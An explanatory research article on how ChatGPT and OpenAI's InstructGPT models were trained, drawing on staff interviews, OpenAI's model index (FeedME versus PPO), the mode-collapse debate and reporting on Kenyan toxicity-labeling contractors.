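Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is a possible next reply, and $R$ is the score of the finished conversation. With a Q function, a clarifying question could earn credit for the better answer it leads to. Schulman expected OpenAI to need something like this before long, but he hadn't yet seen a case in his own area that required it. He later said he had been working on a chat assistant for months by then, so his remark is good evidence that ChatGPT's training scored one reply at a time, as "the same methods" would suggest.

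Schulman also described repeated rounds of collecting new comparisons, refitting the reward model and doing more reinforcement learning. This matches the most natural reading of "several iterations" in the launch post, though he was describing the general method and did not say how many rounds there were.

### Interviews in early 2023

Long Ouyang and Ryan Lowe, two of the InstructGPT paper's leading authors, spoke to the software company Arize a few months after ChatGPT's launch. In Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, Lowe finds it funny that GPT-3.5 had been available since much earlier in 2022 but became popular only as a free assistant. He recommends trying InstructGPT, which he considers better than ChatGPT in some ways and worse in others.

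Ouyang says that OpenAI sometimes skips the demonstrations when a model with a few examples in its prompt already gives acceptable answers. He isn't talking about ChatGPT, for which trainers did write demonstrations, but his remark shows that people at OpenAI used "RLHF" for procedures both with and without that step. A colleague could therefore use "the same methods" loosely.

The best-known account is *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), published in *MIT Technology Review* on 3 March 2023. Heaven interviewed Schulman and three colleagues: Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT; Jan Leike, who led the alignment team and had been a team lead on InstructGPT; and Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. The magazine edited their answers for length and clarity.

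Fedus said that the team had used a fine-tuning method similar to InstructGPT's and had "added some conversational data and tuned the training process a bit". OpenAI therefore hadn't wanted to present ChatGPT as a fundamental advance. The conversational data turned out to have "a big positive impact". His comment about the training process is the clearest sign that OpenAI changed something besides the data, but it is very vague. He could have meant a different learning rate, a weaker KL penalty, more rounds or a new way of mixing datasets.

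His account has two further weaknesses as evidence. An online career profile, The Org's *William Fedus*, lists him at Google until July 2022 and at OpenAI from September. If these dates are right, he saw only the last three months of the work before the launch. He also said that ChatGPT and InstructGPT were fine-tuned from the same language model. The models in the InstructGPT paper started from GPT-3, so he must have meant the newer models that OpenAI sold under the InstructGPT name. His "a bit" therefore describes how much ChatGPT differed from those newer models, and it could have differed more from the ones in the paper.

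Schulman and Leike both played down the technical advance. Schulman said scores on standard benchmarks didn't differ substantially between the models, but ChatGPT was easier to use and better at inferring what a user wanted. Leike pointed out that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. He said OpenAI had made the system "more aligned with what humans want to do with it".

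Leike also said that the ratings reflected much of what OpenAI had wanted from InstructGPT, such as truthfulness, along with new requirements for an assistant. ChatGPT should ask a follow-up question when a request is unclear, make clear that it is an AI, not claim abilities it lacks, and refuse requests it isn't supposed to fulfill. OpenAI admitted in the launch post that the model usually guesses what an unclear request means, so training had only partly succeeded in getting it to ask follow-up questions.

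The phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", which became familiar to ChatGPT's users, apparently spread through the ratings. Leike said that nobody had put it in explicitly and that raters had ranked it highly. Agarwal was less certain, but thought that raters had begun to prefer responses in which the model didn't pretend to be something else. If so, the reward model learned to give such responses higher scores and PPO made them more common, so the phrase could have spread without any change to the algorithm.

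Agarwal said that ChatGPT "automatically learned refusal behavior" from human preferences. That may be true of the learning step, but it leaves out why the raters preferred refusals. According to Fortune, OpenAI had written guidelines for its reviewers by July 2022, so the raters were probably following rules about what the model should decline.

According to Leike, all the preference data "got merged into one training run", which seems to conflict with the "several iterations" in the launch post. Both can be true if OpenAI collected rankings over several rounds and then used all of them for the final model. The last reward model would then have learned from both old and new rankings, which the launch post doesn't specify. But Leike may only have meant that rankings about helpfulness, truthfulness and toxicity went into the same run.

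### How the project began

Schulman gave the fullest history of the project in May 2024, when he was leading post-training (everything after pretraining) at OpenAI. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT. He said that people usually have follow-up questions and the model sometimes needs to ask what they meant, so after the first version of WebGPT it was clear to the team that the next one should hold a conversation.

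The team spent most of 2022 building this assistant on a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training at the beginning of that year. At first it could browse the web, like WebGPT. Schulman said they later played this feature down because the model already knew so much that browsing wasn't the most interesting thing about it. They gave the assistant to friends and family while they considered a public release. This agrees with Schulman's statement to Heaven a year earlier that testers had used earlier versions for a few months.

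OpenAI's main reinforcement learning project was instruction following, not chat, because it was selling the instruction-following models. When GPT-4 finished pretraining in August 2022, OpenAI first fine-tuned it with the instruction-following methods. The results were sometimes amazing and sometimes "pretty unhinged", and people forgot about chat for a while. Schulman's team developed chat, which he called an "alternative branch", further and eventually combined the instruction and chat datasets to get the strengths of both.

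Fedus described a version of InstructGPT with conversations added, while Schulman described a separate chat project that took in InstructGPT's data near the end. The final mixture of data could be the same either way, but Schulman's account adds months of earlier development on a model that had its own data, its own testers and, at first, its own tool.

A chatbot descended from WebGPT rather than InstructGPT could still use "the same methods as InstructGPT". As Schulman had explained to Chauhan, the WebGPT team used the same three steps, which both projects had adapted from earlier work on human preferences.

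The launch post left open whether InstructGPT's rankings went into ChatGPT's reward model. Schulman told Patel that the team mixed "all the datasets", which suggests that they did, as does Leike's remark about merging preference data. This is weak evidence, because neither man was answering that question.

### Why chat was easier to judge

Schulman also gave Patel a reason conversational data might work better than instructions. The earlier models had to complete a text, but in a nice or helpful way. He called this "a pretty poorly defined task" and said it was confusing for both the model and the person labeling the data.

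A prompt might be the first paragraph of a letter complaining about a late delivery. The user may want the rest of the letter, a more polite version of the paragraph or a reply from the company. A labeler has to pick one of these before ranking the responses, and two careful labelers who pick differently will produce contradictory rankings. In a chat, the user sends the same paragraph to an assistant. The request may still be unclear, but the labeler knows that the model is playing the assistant and can prefer a response that asks what the user wants.

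Schulman said that people already had an intuitive idea of what "a helpful robot" should be like, so the model developed a more coherent personality and it became easier to get sensible behavior reliably. His explanation is plausible and would account for how some added conversations could have the large effect Fedus described. OpenAI could test it by comparing how often trainers agreed about ChatGPT's replies with the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers, but the company hasn't published a figure for ChatGPT.

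Schulman gave only one number, and it was for the fix to a smaller problem. Early versions of ChatGPT claimed to have done things they couldn't do, such as sending an email or calling an Uber. The team collected a few examples in which the model explains that it can't do such things. He recalled "something like 30", mixed in with the other data, and said that they also corrected the model's claims about many abilities they didn't cover. For comparison, 30 examples would be about 0.2% of InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstration prompts. He wasn't sure of the number and didn't say exactly when the team made this fix.

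### Whether outsiders could have built it

Patel asked whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. "Not exactly," Schulman replied. He couldn't remember which models customers could fine-tune at the time. He thought an outsider could have made something "decently close" if GPT-3.5 had been one of them, but not with a single pass of fine-tuning on purely human-written data.

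He reasoned that a model has trouble fitting even excellent text written by people because it may not be capable of producing that text itself. (The published transcript says "capable", but the argument only makes sense with "not capable".) He recommended several rounds of training, either with reinforcement learning, "which we did", or with supervised fine-tuning on model outputs that people have edited. An edited output stays close to what the model can already write, and each round starts from better drafts. The suggestions that OpenAI showed ChatGPT's trainers while they wrote may have worked similarly.

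OpenAI wrote in the launch post that it "can" fine-tune the model with PPO, which left a small doubt about whether it had. Schulman was in a position to know, and his "Which we did" also shows that OpenAI used reinforcement learning on ChatGPT. It doesn't show how much reinforcement learning improved the model.

Schulman said that putting a chat interface on an earlier model would also have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. That model, evidently text-davinci-003, was another instruction-following model trained with reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had released shortly before ChatGPT. He said it was good at writing and poetry but worse than ChatGPT at factual accuracy and at knowing its own limitations. By this account, the chat work mainly made the model more reliable and more honest about what it could do, and OpenAI was already selling a model with much of the rest of ChatGPT's ability.

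Accounts from 2025 and 2026 add little about the training data. Stanford HAI's *ChatGPT and the Art of Post Training* (2025) announces a seminar that Schulman gave on 28 January 2025 with Barret Zoph, a former OpenAI vice president for post-training. The abstract covers the path from the first prototypes to a large product and names fine-tuning for conversation as one of the challenges, but gives no details. Jiayi Weng, who joined OpenAI in July 2022, states on his résumé that he is sixth on ChatGPT's contributor list. His interview in WhynotTV Podcast's *Jiayi Weng on OpenAI & AI Infrastructure* (2026) is about the company's training infrastructure.

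A summary of a later interview is titled *John Schulman: ChatGPT Could Have Been Built in 2018*, but Schulman's claim in the quotation beneath the title is weaker. He says that with full hindsight, a few people could have reached "GPT 3.5 level" in 2018 or 2019. He is talking about the strength of a language model, and the quotation doesn't cover the work of turning one into a chatbot.

### Was "slight" a fair description?

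In the launch post, OpenAI located the differences from InstructGPT in "the data collection setup". Most of what the staff said later does concern data, but not all of it:

| Later testimony | In the launch post's methods section? | Beyond data collection? |
|---|---|---|
| New conversational data | Yes | No |
| Instruction and chat data combined | Yes, for supervised fine-tuning | No |
| New requirements for an assistant's replies | No | No |
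| About 30 examples about missing abilities | No | No |
| Training process tuned "a bit" | No | Yes |
| Web browsing, later played down | No | Yes, but it may not have affected the released model |
| Separate project that began with WebGPT | No | Yes, though this is history and not a training method |

One reason to think "slight" was fair is that none of the builders describes a new kind of reward model or a replacement for PPO. Weeks before the launch, Schulman told Chauhan that people were still using PPO in roughly its original form. OpenAI also named the main changes to the data in the same section of the launch post, so it can hardly have used "slight" to hide them. And people who knew both instruction and chat models thought they were close. Lowe found each better in some ways, and Schulman thought that a chat interface on an instruction model would have got most of the way to ChatGPT.

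The circumstances of the launch also make an innocent explanation likely. Willison (2023) quotes a press report that some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced that it had gained a million users within five days. The people who wrote the launch post expected the research preview to be small, and they had little reason to think that researchers would study two paragraphs of the post for years.

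Schulman's view of what matters is the best argument against calling the differences in data collection "slight". If data quality often matters more than algorithmic details, then changing how people produce the data can change the model in a major way, even when every formula stays the same. By the builders' accounts, the labelers got a clearer task and new standards for a good reply, and the conversations had a big effect. By calling the differences slight, OpenAI directs readers to the algorithm, where the InstructGPT paper is already a good guide, and makes the data collection they would need to reproduce sound minor.

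OpenAI had reasons to stress continuity. Agarwal told Heaven that the team hadn't seen ChatGPT as a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already in use. Schulman said ChatGPT seemed ready to release as long as it was more factual and safer than InstructGPT and other available models, and the team's "limited evaluations" suggested it was. Both arguments are easier to make about a small change to a familiar model. This doesn't show that the wording was dishonest, since the builders may have believed what they wrote.

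By 2023, ChatGPT's success had given anyone who had worked on the conversational data a reason to think it important, so the later accounts may exaggerate its role. By 2024, Schulman was remembering a neglected side project that had become famous. Fedus and Schulman also still worked at OpenAI when they gave these interviews, so they had a commercial reason to leave out details that would help competitors. But the claim that the conversational data mattered doesn't depend on one person's memory. Fedus made it three months after the launch, and Schulman independently gave a reason for it a year later.

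OpenAI's word "slight" was therefore a poor description of the changes to the data, though it would have been reasonable for the changes to the algorithm. Fedus's remark about tuning the training process is harder to judge because he never said what the team had tuned, but it does show that the launch post's list of differences was incomplete.

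## OpenAI's records of which released models were trained with PPO

In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, OpenAI had already described a change of training algorithm as a slight difference. For most of 2022, the InstructGPT models it sold to customers were trained without a reward model or PPO. Many outsiders, including researchers who studied the models' behavior closely, still assumed they were trained with RLHF.

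### The January 2022 footnote

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on its API, the paid service through which developers use its language models. It called RLHF its "core technique" for training InstructGPT and described the three steps, ending with PPO. In a footnote, it added that the API versions were updated models, trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe in a forthcoming publication.

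That publication doesn't seem to have appeared. The InstructGPT paper came out in March 2022, but it describes the PPO models, not the method used to train the models OpenAI was selling. OpenAI named that method and summarized it in one sentence on a documentation page late that year.

OpenAI used the same name for the models it had tested and the models it sold, so readers who missed the footnote were unlikely to notice the difference. The results in the announcement came from the paper's models. Trade publications treated the two sets of models as the same. InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) presented InstructGPT as a new default tool and said that OpenAI had used RLHF to fine-tune GPT-3. *A Kinder, Gentler Language Model*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also described PPO as a step in InstructGPT's training,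 which is correct only for the models in the paper.

### The model index

The documentation page was called "Model index for researchers", and on it OpenAI listed its released models with their training methods. OpenAI has since removed the page. A copy survives in a public web archive, and some researchers copied its entries into their papers. According to *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI listed text-davinci-002 under a method called FeedME and text-davinci-003 under PPO, with reward models trained on human comparisons. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) also covers text-davinci-001 and gives the models that OpenAI started from:

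| Model | Starting point | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the InstructGPT paper | GPT-3 | SFT, reward model, PPO |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci, the largest GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002, the base of the GPT-3.5 series | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 series, as an improvement on text-davinci-002 | PPO |

OpenAI had trained code-davinci-002 on ordinary text and billions of lines of source code. The index also listed FeedME for two smaller models, text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001, but at first it listed no method for the smallest, text-ada-001.

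### How FeedME works

FeedME stands for "Feedback Made Easy". OpenAI defined it as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. That implies roughly these steps:

1. Existing models write responses to prompts.
2. Labelers score each response from 1 to 7.
3. OpenAI keeps the responses that scored 7, discards the others, and adds the kept ones to the demonstrations that people wrote.
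4. OpenAI fine-tunes a language model to imitate everything in the combined set.

InstructGPT's labelers had given each response a quality score from 1 to 7 as well as ranking it, so OpenAI could run FeedME on "the same human feedback data", as it wrote in the footnote. OpenAI published no formula, but the description amounts to the ordinary SFT loss on a larger dataset:

$$D = D_{\text{human}} \cup \{(x,y) : q(x,y) = 7\}$$

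Here $D_{\text{human}}$ is the set of demonstrations, and $q(x,y)$ is the labeler's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$.

Suppose four models each write a wedding toast, and a labeler scores the toasts 7, 7, 6 and 2. FeedME trains the new model to imitate the two 7s equally. It doesn't use the other two toasts, so the model learns nothing from the difference between them. A reward model trained on a ranking of the same toasts would learn that the 6 is better than the 2, and also which of the two 7s the labeler preferred.

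More importantly, a model trained with PPO keeps receiving scores for its own new responses, while one trained with FeedME learns from a dataset completed before training starts and gets no scores for what it writes. The FeedME model therefore can't learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, but it also can't discover responses better than those already in the dataset.

Some contributors to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, have argued that imitating top-rated outputs is still a kind of reinforcement learning. The mathematics partly supports them. The simplest reinforcement learning algorithms for language models change the policy $\pi$ in the direction

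$$\nabla J = E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward. If $r$ is 1 for a response rated 7 and 0 for any other, the low-rated responses vanish from the average, and what remains is the direction that supervised fine-tuning on the kept responses would take. But this only holds if the responses come from the current policy. Someone would have to sample from the model, rate the samples, train on the best and then sample again from the changed model.

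OpenAI described no such loop. A comment under the November 2022 forum post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that Jan Leike said the samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few, if any, from base models. FeedME as OpenAI described it is therefore supervised learning, which is what OpenAI called it.

Leike's answer leaves unclear how the earlier models were trained. If some of them were PPO models from the InstructGPT research, text-davinci-002 learned to imitate text written by RLHF models without being trained with reinforcement learning itself.

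### When the index appeared

Forum accounts differ on when the index was released. One participant in a 2025 argument says October 2022. But a comment under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* describes the index as just released and cites its entry for text-davinci-003, and Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives 28 November as that model's release date. Scale was well placed to know, since it supplied human feedback for the model.

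That commenter probably saw a version of the index from 28 November or soon after, the week ChatGPT launched. OpenAI may have posted a shorter version in October. If so, the update's author missed it while researching this very question in mid-November, and knew of no published information except the January footnote.

The name "GPT-3.5" is also consistent with the later date. One forum contributor recalls that the name wasn't public before the index, so customers didn't know that text-davinci-002 was built on a newer base model than GPT-3. OpenAI used the name in its ChatGPT launch post on 30 November, which linked to a page about the series.

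### The mode collapse mistake

The clearest example of the damage is *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which the AI safety company Conjecture published on 8 November 2022. Its pseudonymous author, Janus, used "mode collapse" to mean a model's strong bias toward particular outputs when many others would be reasonable. The original title was *Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF*, and most of the examples came from text-davinci-002.

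When Janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?", it replied in nearly the same words each time that there is no one answer to this question. It often gave its next token a probability above 99%, while the older base model davinci produced varied replies. Janus then asked both models for a random integer between 0 and 100. Davinci came fairly close to the unbiased probability of about 1% for each number, with a slight bias toward 42, whereas text-davinci-002 was strongly biased toward 97. With other wordings, text-davinci-002's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10% and 70%. When the prompt said that the number came from a fair die, it was biased toward the highest one.

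Some people suggested to Janus that the model simply behaved as if its temperature were lower. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. At temperature $T$, each probability $p$ becomes proportional to $p^{1/T}$. Raising the temperature to 1.4 barely changed the replies to the question about bugs, and at 1.9 they turned into nonsense before they became usefully varied. If one token has a probability of 99% and a single alternative has 1%, a temperature of 1.4 still leaves the first token at about 96%. Higher temperatures also raise the probabilities of the tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens in a real model.

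Janus also edited replies partway through and let the model continue. The model usually incorporated the edit and then returned to almost the same ending, in one case word for word.

RLHF looked like a good explanation for all this. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the whole distribution of text that people write, but reinforcement learning rewards it for whatever scores highest, which can be a single answer. Janus had also discussed these behaviors with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected that RLHF wasn't involved. The acknowledgments in *Mysteries of mode collapse* thank people at OpenAI for useful discussions but don't show whether those people knew how the company had trained text-davinci-002.

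Janus corrected the error by 23 November in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, reporting that "multiple credible sources" had said text-davinci-002 was not an RLHF model. Janus also reported finding OpenAI's January footnote only on the day of the correction, apologized for helping to spread the error, and admitted perhaps mistaking the lack of contradiction for confirmation.

The correction invalidated the post's explanation but not its observations. Some of its other examples did come from RLHF models, including a summarization model that OpenAI had deliberately overoptimized. That model forced posts into one template, which included misspellings. Janus concluded that both RLHF and the still unidentified method could cause mode collapse.

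In early 2023, other researchers at the same company compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO. The PPO model didn't concentrate its answers on 97. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the answers from the base model, davinci, weren't consistently more varied than those from the fine-tuned models. The researchers also gave davinci one of the original story prompts, in which text-davinci-002 had kept making the narrator walk out. Davinci's narrator also left in six of ten attempts. This is weak evidence because they used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive.

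The researchers suggested that the KL penalty may protect RLHF models from collapse, since ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such limit. This can be only part of the answer, because InstructGPT's penalty measured distance from the model after SFT and so wouldn't restore variety that SFT had already removed. Although the researchers were working to correct the first mistake, they also confused OpenAI's models. They had begun with the wrong base model, davinci, until commenters told them that both newer models started from code-davinci-002.

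Their comparison rules out text-davinci-002 as evidence against RLHF, but it doesn't show that RLHF preserves variety. They tried few prompts and mostly measured the choice of a single number. One commenter who had generated a lot of poetry found text-davinci-003 much more monotonous than text-davinci-002. Measuring single tokens would miss repetition in a model that can vary its wording at every step but still ends every story the same way. The researchers later added that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which appeared after they wrote their post, showed that RLHF made that model's probabilities less reliable.

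The index could also lead people to credit PPO with every difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Scale found that text-davinci-003 wrote about 65% more when given identical prompts, and averaged 42 words when asked for a one-sentence summary, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002. PPO would be expected to have this effect if the reward model had learned labelers' preference for long answers. But OpenAI warned in the index that it generally used the best data available at the time, so even models trained with the same method could have learned from different data. Newer data could account for some or all of the extra length.

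### The dispute over whether OpenAI lied

In February 2025, a LessWrong contributor cited the InstructGPT models as a definitive case of OpenAI lying about its research. Another replied that OpenAI had never explicitly said text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper. The second granted that the documentation made it easy to think so, and that OpenAI as an organization had done little to clear up the confusion, though individual researchers had.

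The accuser answered with a challenge to name anyone who had read the documentation correctly between the January announcement and the index. Leike's public explanation didn't count because it came afterward. The accuser argued that if every reader misunderstands a statement for ten months, its author has lied or at least been extremely misleading. The accuser was less sure about the period after the index appeared.

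The footnote is the main reason not to call this a lie. OpenAI attached it to the sentence saying that InstructGPT models were now the default, and used it to say that the training method was different. A company that wanted to hide the difference would have had no reason to mention it. OpenAI also helped readers by correctly stating there that the models on sale were updated versions and had learned from the same feedback.

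"Slightly" was a bad description of a method without a reward model or PPO. The announcement was largely about RLHF, and OpenAI called the release the first use of its alignment research in a product, so readers naturally concluded that the product had been trained with RLHF. OpenAI then didn't publish what it had promised, while customers and researchers repeated the error. The public record supports the charge that OpenAI misled its readers and was slow to correct them. It doesn't show that anyone at the company meant to deceive them, which an accusation of lying requires.

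The challenge to find one careful reader is also weaker than it sounds. It shows that the footnote failed to inform people, but readers can all miss a true statement if it appears where few people look.

### Two meanings of "InstructGPT"

Within a year, OpenAI changed the base model and the training method of the products it sold as InstructGPT, but kept the name. People at OpenAI used the name for both these products and the research models in the paper. In the interview with Arize, Long Ouyang describes InstructGPT as a method built around a reward model and reinforcement learning, then recommends trying it as a "public model" on OpenAI's website.

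Liam Fedus told Heaven that ChatGPT and InstructGPT came from the same language model. Going by the index, his remark fits only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which belong to the GPT-3.5 series, because text-davinci-001 started from GPT-3, like the paper's models. Heaven's summary mixes up GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, describing InstructGPT as a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in January 2022. In its announcement that month, OpenAI said it had fine-tuned GPT-3.

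Fedus said the team "tuned the training process a bit", but he didn't name the model he was comparing ChatGPT with. Text-davinci-003 is the more natural reading, because both it and ChatGPT had gone through PPO. If he meant text-davinci-002, "a bit" would have to include adding a reward model and reinforcement learning. That seems too large a change for the phrase, although OpenAI had called the same gap slight in January.

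The launch post leaves open whether the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT had already had some fine-tuning, but the shared base may also settle this. Since text-davinci-002 started from code-davinci-002, the shared "language model" was most likely code-davinci-002 or something close to it, if Fedus used the term strictly. ChatGPT would then have started from a model without FeedME training.

### Why the inference about ChatGPT is sounder

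People who believed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model had read about PPO in the InstructGPT paper and assumed it applied to whatever else OpenAI called InstructGPT. The evidence for PPO in ChatGPT is more direct, because OpenAI's launch post named RLHF, reward models and PPO in its account of how it trained "this model". If ChatGPT were another FeedME model, that account would be false, not just vague. John Schulman later said that the team did use reinforcement learning, which makes it even less likely that ChatGPT was a FeedME model.

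The index adds some circumstantial support. Text-davinci-003 came out two days before ChatGPT, so OpenAI had already used PPO to train a GPT-3.5 model it considered good enough to sell.

The index is less help with ChatGPT's data. "The InstructGPT dataset" in the launch post probably means the demonstrations used to train the paper's models. But OpenAI's product team had a second dataset with the same name, which combined human demonstrations with model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. If OpenAI meant that dataset, ChatGPT's supervised training included text that earlier models had written and labelers had only approved. That would be a real departure from the paper's first step, in which people wrote the demonstrations, though OpenAI could still have called the methods "the same".

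## Reporting on who the trainers were

OpenAI didn't say in its launch post who its AI trainers were. People's beliefs about them come mostly from the InstructGPT paper and news reports. Three are common: that the paper's roughly 40 labelers also trained ChatGPT, that workers in Kenya did its RLHF, and that OpenAI needed a very large workforce. Each contains some truth, but the evidence doesn't establish any of them as stated.

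### InstructGPT's labelers

Ouyang and colleagues thank 39 labelers by name, in a list of 40 entries that repeats one name. Among them is Alexej Savreux, whom NBC News profiled in May 2023 as one of the contractors behind ChatGPT. Geo News' *$15/hour contractors fuelling ChatGPT's power* (2023) retells the profile and describes him as a 34-year-old from Kansas City who had made fast-food sandwiches, worked as a custodian and done sound for live theater. According to The News International, his work as an AI trainer included labeling photos and making predictions for text generation. Techzine's *‘OpenAI pays human contractors as little as $15 an hour’* takes that figure from the same NBC report.

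The name is unusual, and both the paper and the profile concern contractors who trained OpenAI's models, so this is almost certainly the same person. It is less clear when he worked on ChatGPT. The News International says only that he did the work in recent years, and by May 2023 ChatGPT had been public for five months and OpenAI had updated it several times. He could have worked on it before the launch, after it or both. A journalist could also have counted his work on InstructGPT as training ChatGPT.

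Counting it that way would be defensible, because OpenAI mixed "the InstructGPT dataset" into ChatGPT's supervised fine-tuning data. The people who wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations therefore very likely helped train ChatGPT, even if OpenAI never hired them again. They may or may not have also written the new conversations and ranked the new replies, and one name is weak evidence either way.

Reporters don't choose their sources at random. One looking for OpenAI's contractors might well start with the paper's acknowledgments, because few other public lists of such people exist. In that case, the match between Savreux and the paper would not be evidence of how many labelers stayed. If NBC had instead picked one of ChatGPT's trainers at random, and all 39 labelers had stayed, the chance of picking one of them would have been 39% with 100 trainers and 3.9% with 1,000. Finding Savreux would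 then favor the smaller team by a factor of ten.

There are better reasons to expect that some of InstructGPT's labelers also worked on ChatGPT. Scale, which had supplied some of those labelers, also provided human feedback for text-davinci-003, released the same week as ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues write that they kept the team small to communicate closely with people who did the task full-time. By 2022, those people knew OpenAI's instructions well, and replacing all of them would have been wasteful. Some of them probably stayed, but nobody has published a number.

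### The workers at Sama

The belief about Kenya goes back to an investigation TIME magazine published on 18 January 2023. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm that employed workers in Kenya. He reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers.

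OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, for labeling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen workers formed three teams, one for each subject. OpenAI began sending passages that November. Sama canceled the work in February 2022, eight months early, and delivered its last labels in March. OpenAI therefore paid less than agreed, and put the value of the contracts at about $150,000. Sama attributed the cancellation to a separate image-collection project for OpenAI, which appears unrelated to ChatGPT.

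OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, of which the workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Most were junior and earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. Sama disputed the workers' hourly figures, putting them at $1.46 to $3.74, and said that the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, quality checks and team leaders.

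Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said it asked for 70. At $12.50 an hour, $150,000 buys 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 shifts, which is enough to label roughly 93,000 passages at Sama's rate or 200,000 to 330,000 at the rate the workers gave. Sama's figure fits the "tens of thousands" of passages better, unless several people labeled each passage or the workers often missed their targets.

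All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred. They described the counseling as rare and unhelpful, but Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the labels contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which OpenAI eventually built into ChatGPT, and to efforts to remove toxic text from training data. The detection tool fits the launch post, in which OpenAI said it was using its Moderation API, a separate classifier, to warn about or block some unsafe content. The filtering probably came too late to affect much of the base model's pretraining text, because that model finished training in early 2022, while Sama was still delivering labels. OpenAI could still have used the tool to clean the data it collected afterward.

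### How toxicity labels differ from demonstrations and rankings

A toxicity detector of the kind Perrigo describes works roughly like this:

1. A worker reads a passage and assigns it to a category, such as hate speech.
2. Developers train a detector to predict the category from the passage.
3. When someone uses the chatbot, the detector scores each reply before the user sees it.
4. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software withholds the reply.

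For a single category, the usual training loss is

$$L = -c \ln d(z) - (1-c)\ln\left(1-d(z)\right)$$

where $z$ is the passage, $c$ is 1 if the worker put it in the category and 0 if not, and $d(z)$ is the probability that the detector assigns to the category. If a worker marks a passage as hate speech and the detector gives it a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11. At 20%, the loss is 1.61.

This resembles the reward model's loss, since both train a network to predict a person's judgment. But the detector learns how a person would judge one passage on its own, while the reward model learns which of two responses to the same prompt a person prefers.

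Suppose a user asks how to tell a young child that a grandparent has died. The chatbot writes one gentle reply and one that lists the biological facts of death. Neither is toxic, so a good detector scores both near zero and blocks neither. A trainer ranking them would probably put the gentle one first, and the reward model would learn from that choice.

| | Toxicity label | Demonstration | Ranking |
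|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | One passage | A prompt or conversation | Several replies to the same message |
| What the person does | Picks a category | Writes or edits a reply | Orders the replies from best to worst |
| What it trains | The detector | The chatbot | The reward model |
| Effect on the chatbot | The detector blocks some replies or removes text from training data | The chatbot imitates the reply | PPO makes high-scoring replies more likely |

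Blocking a reply doesn't change the chatbot, so it could write the same thing the next time someone asks. PPO makes such a reply less likely by changing the model's parameters.

At least some of the passages Sama's workers labeled weren't replies to a user. In March 2022, one worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label an explicit story as sexual violence, because it portrayed one character's consent ambiguously. Perrigo traced the text to an erotica website. The worker had no user request to consider and no other version to compare, so her label couldn't have served as a demonstration or a ranking.

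Besides ranking responses, InstructGPT's labelers answered yes-or-no questions about them, including whether they contained sexual or violent content or denigrated a protected group. These judgments are similar to the labels Sama's workers produced. Ouyang and colleagues used them to evaluate the models, while the training losses in the paper use only the labelers' demonstrations and rankings. Whether a label belongs to RLHF therefore depends on what developers train with it, not on who made it or how disturbing the text was.

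### How the Kenyan work came to be called RLHF

Other publications soon left the detector out of the story. The trade magazine B&T began its summary of Perrigo's investigation by saying that ChatGPT "was trained by Kenyan workers", though it went on to mention the labeled examples. It also gave the workers' pay as less than AU$3 a day, although Perrigo had reported an hourly wage.

Kantrowitz (2023), in *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him*, made the link to RLHF explicit. He interviewed Richard Mathenge, who had led a team at Sama, and Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst on that team. In TheWrap's version, *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, he describes the workers sorting text into categories such as child sexual abuse material, erotic content and nonsexual content. He presents this type of work as part of RLHF, which he explains as people labeling content so that bots can learn from the feedback.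 That explanation leaves out the reward model and the reinforcement learning, so it would cover almost any labeling for AI.

Nothing the two men told Kantrowitz suggests that they wrote or ranked chatbot replies. The categories they described match the work Perrigo found in Sama's documents. The dates also count against the RLHF description, because Sama made its last delivery eight months before the launch, and John Schulman's team spent most of 2022 building the chat assistant.

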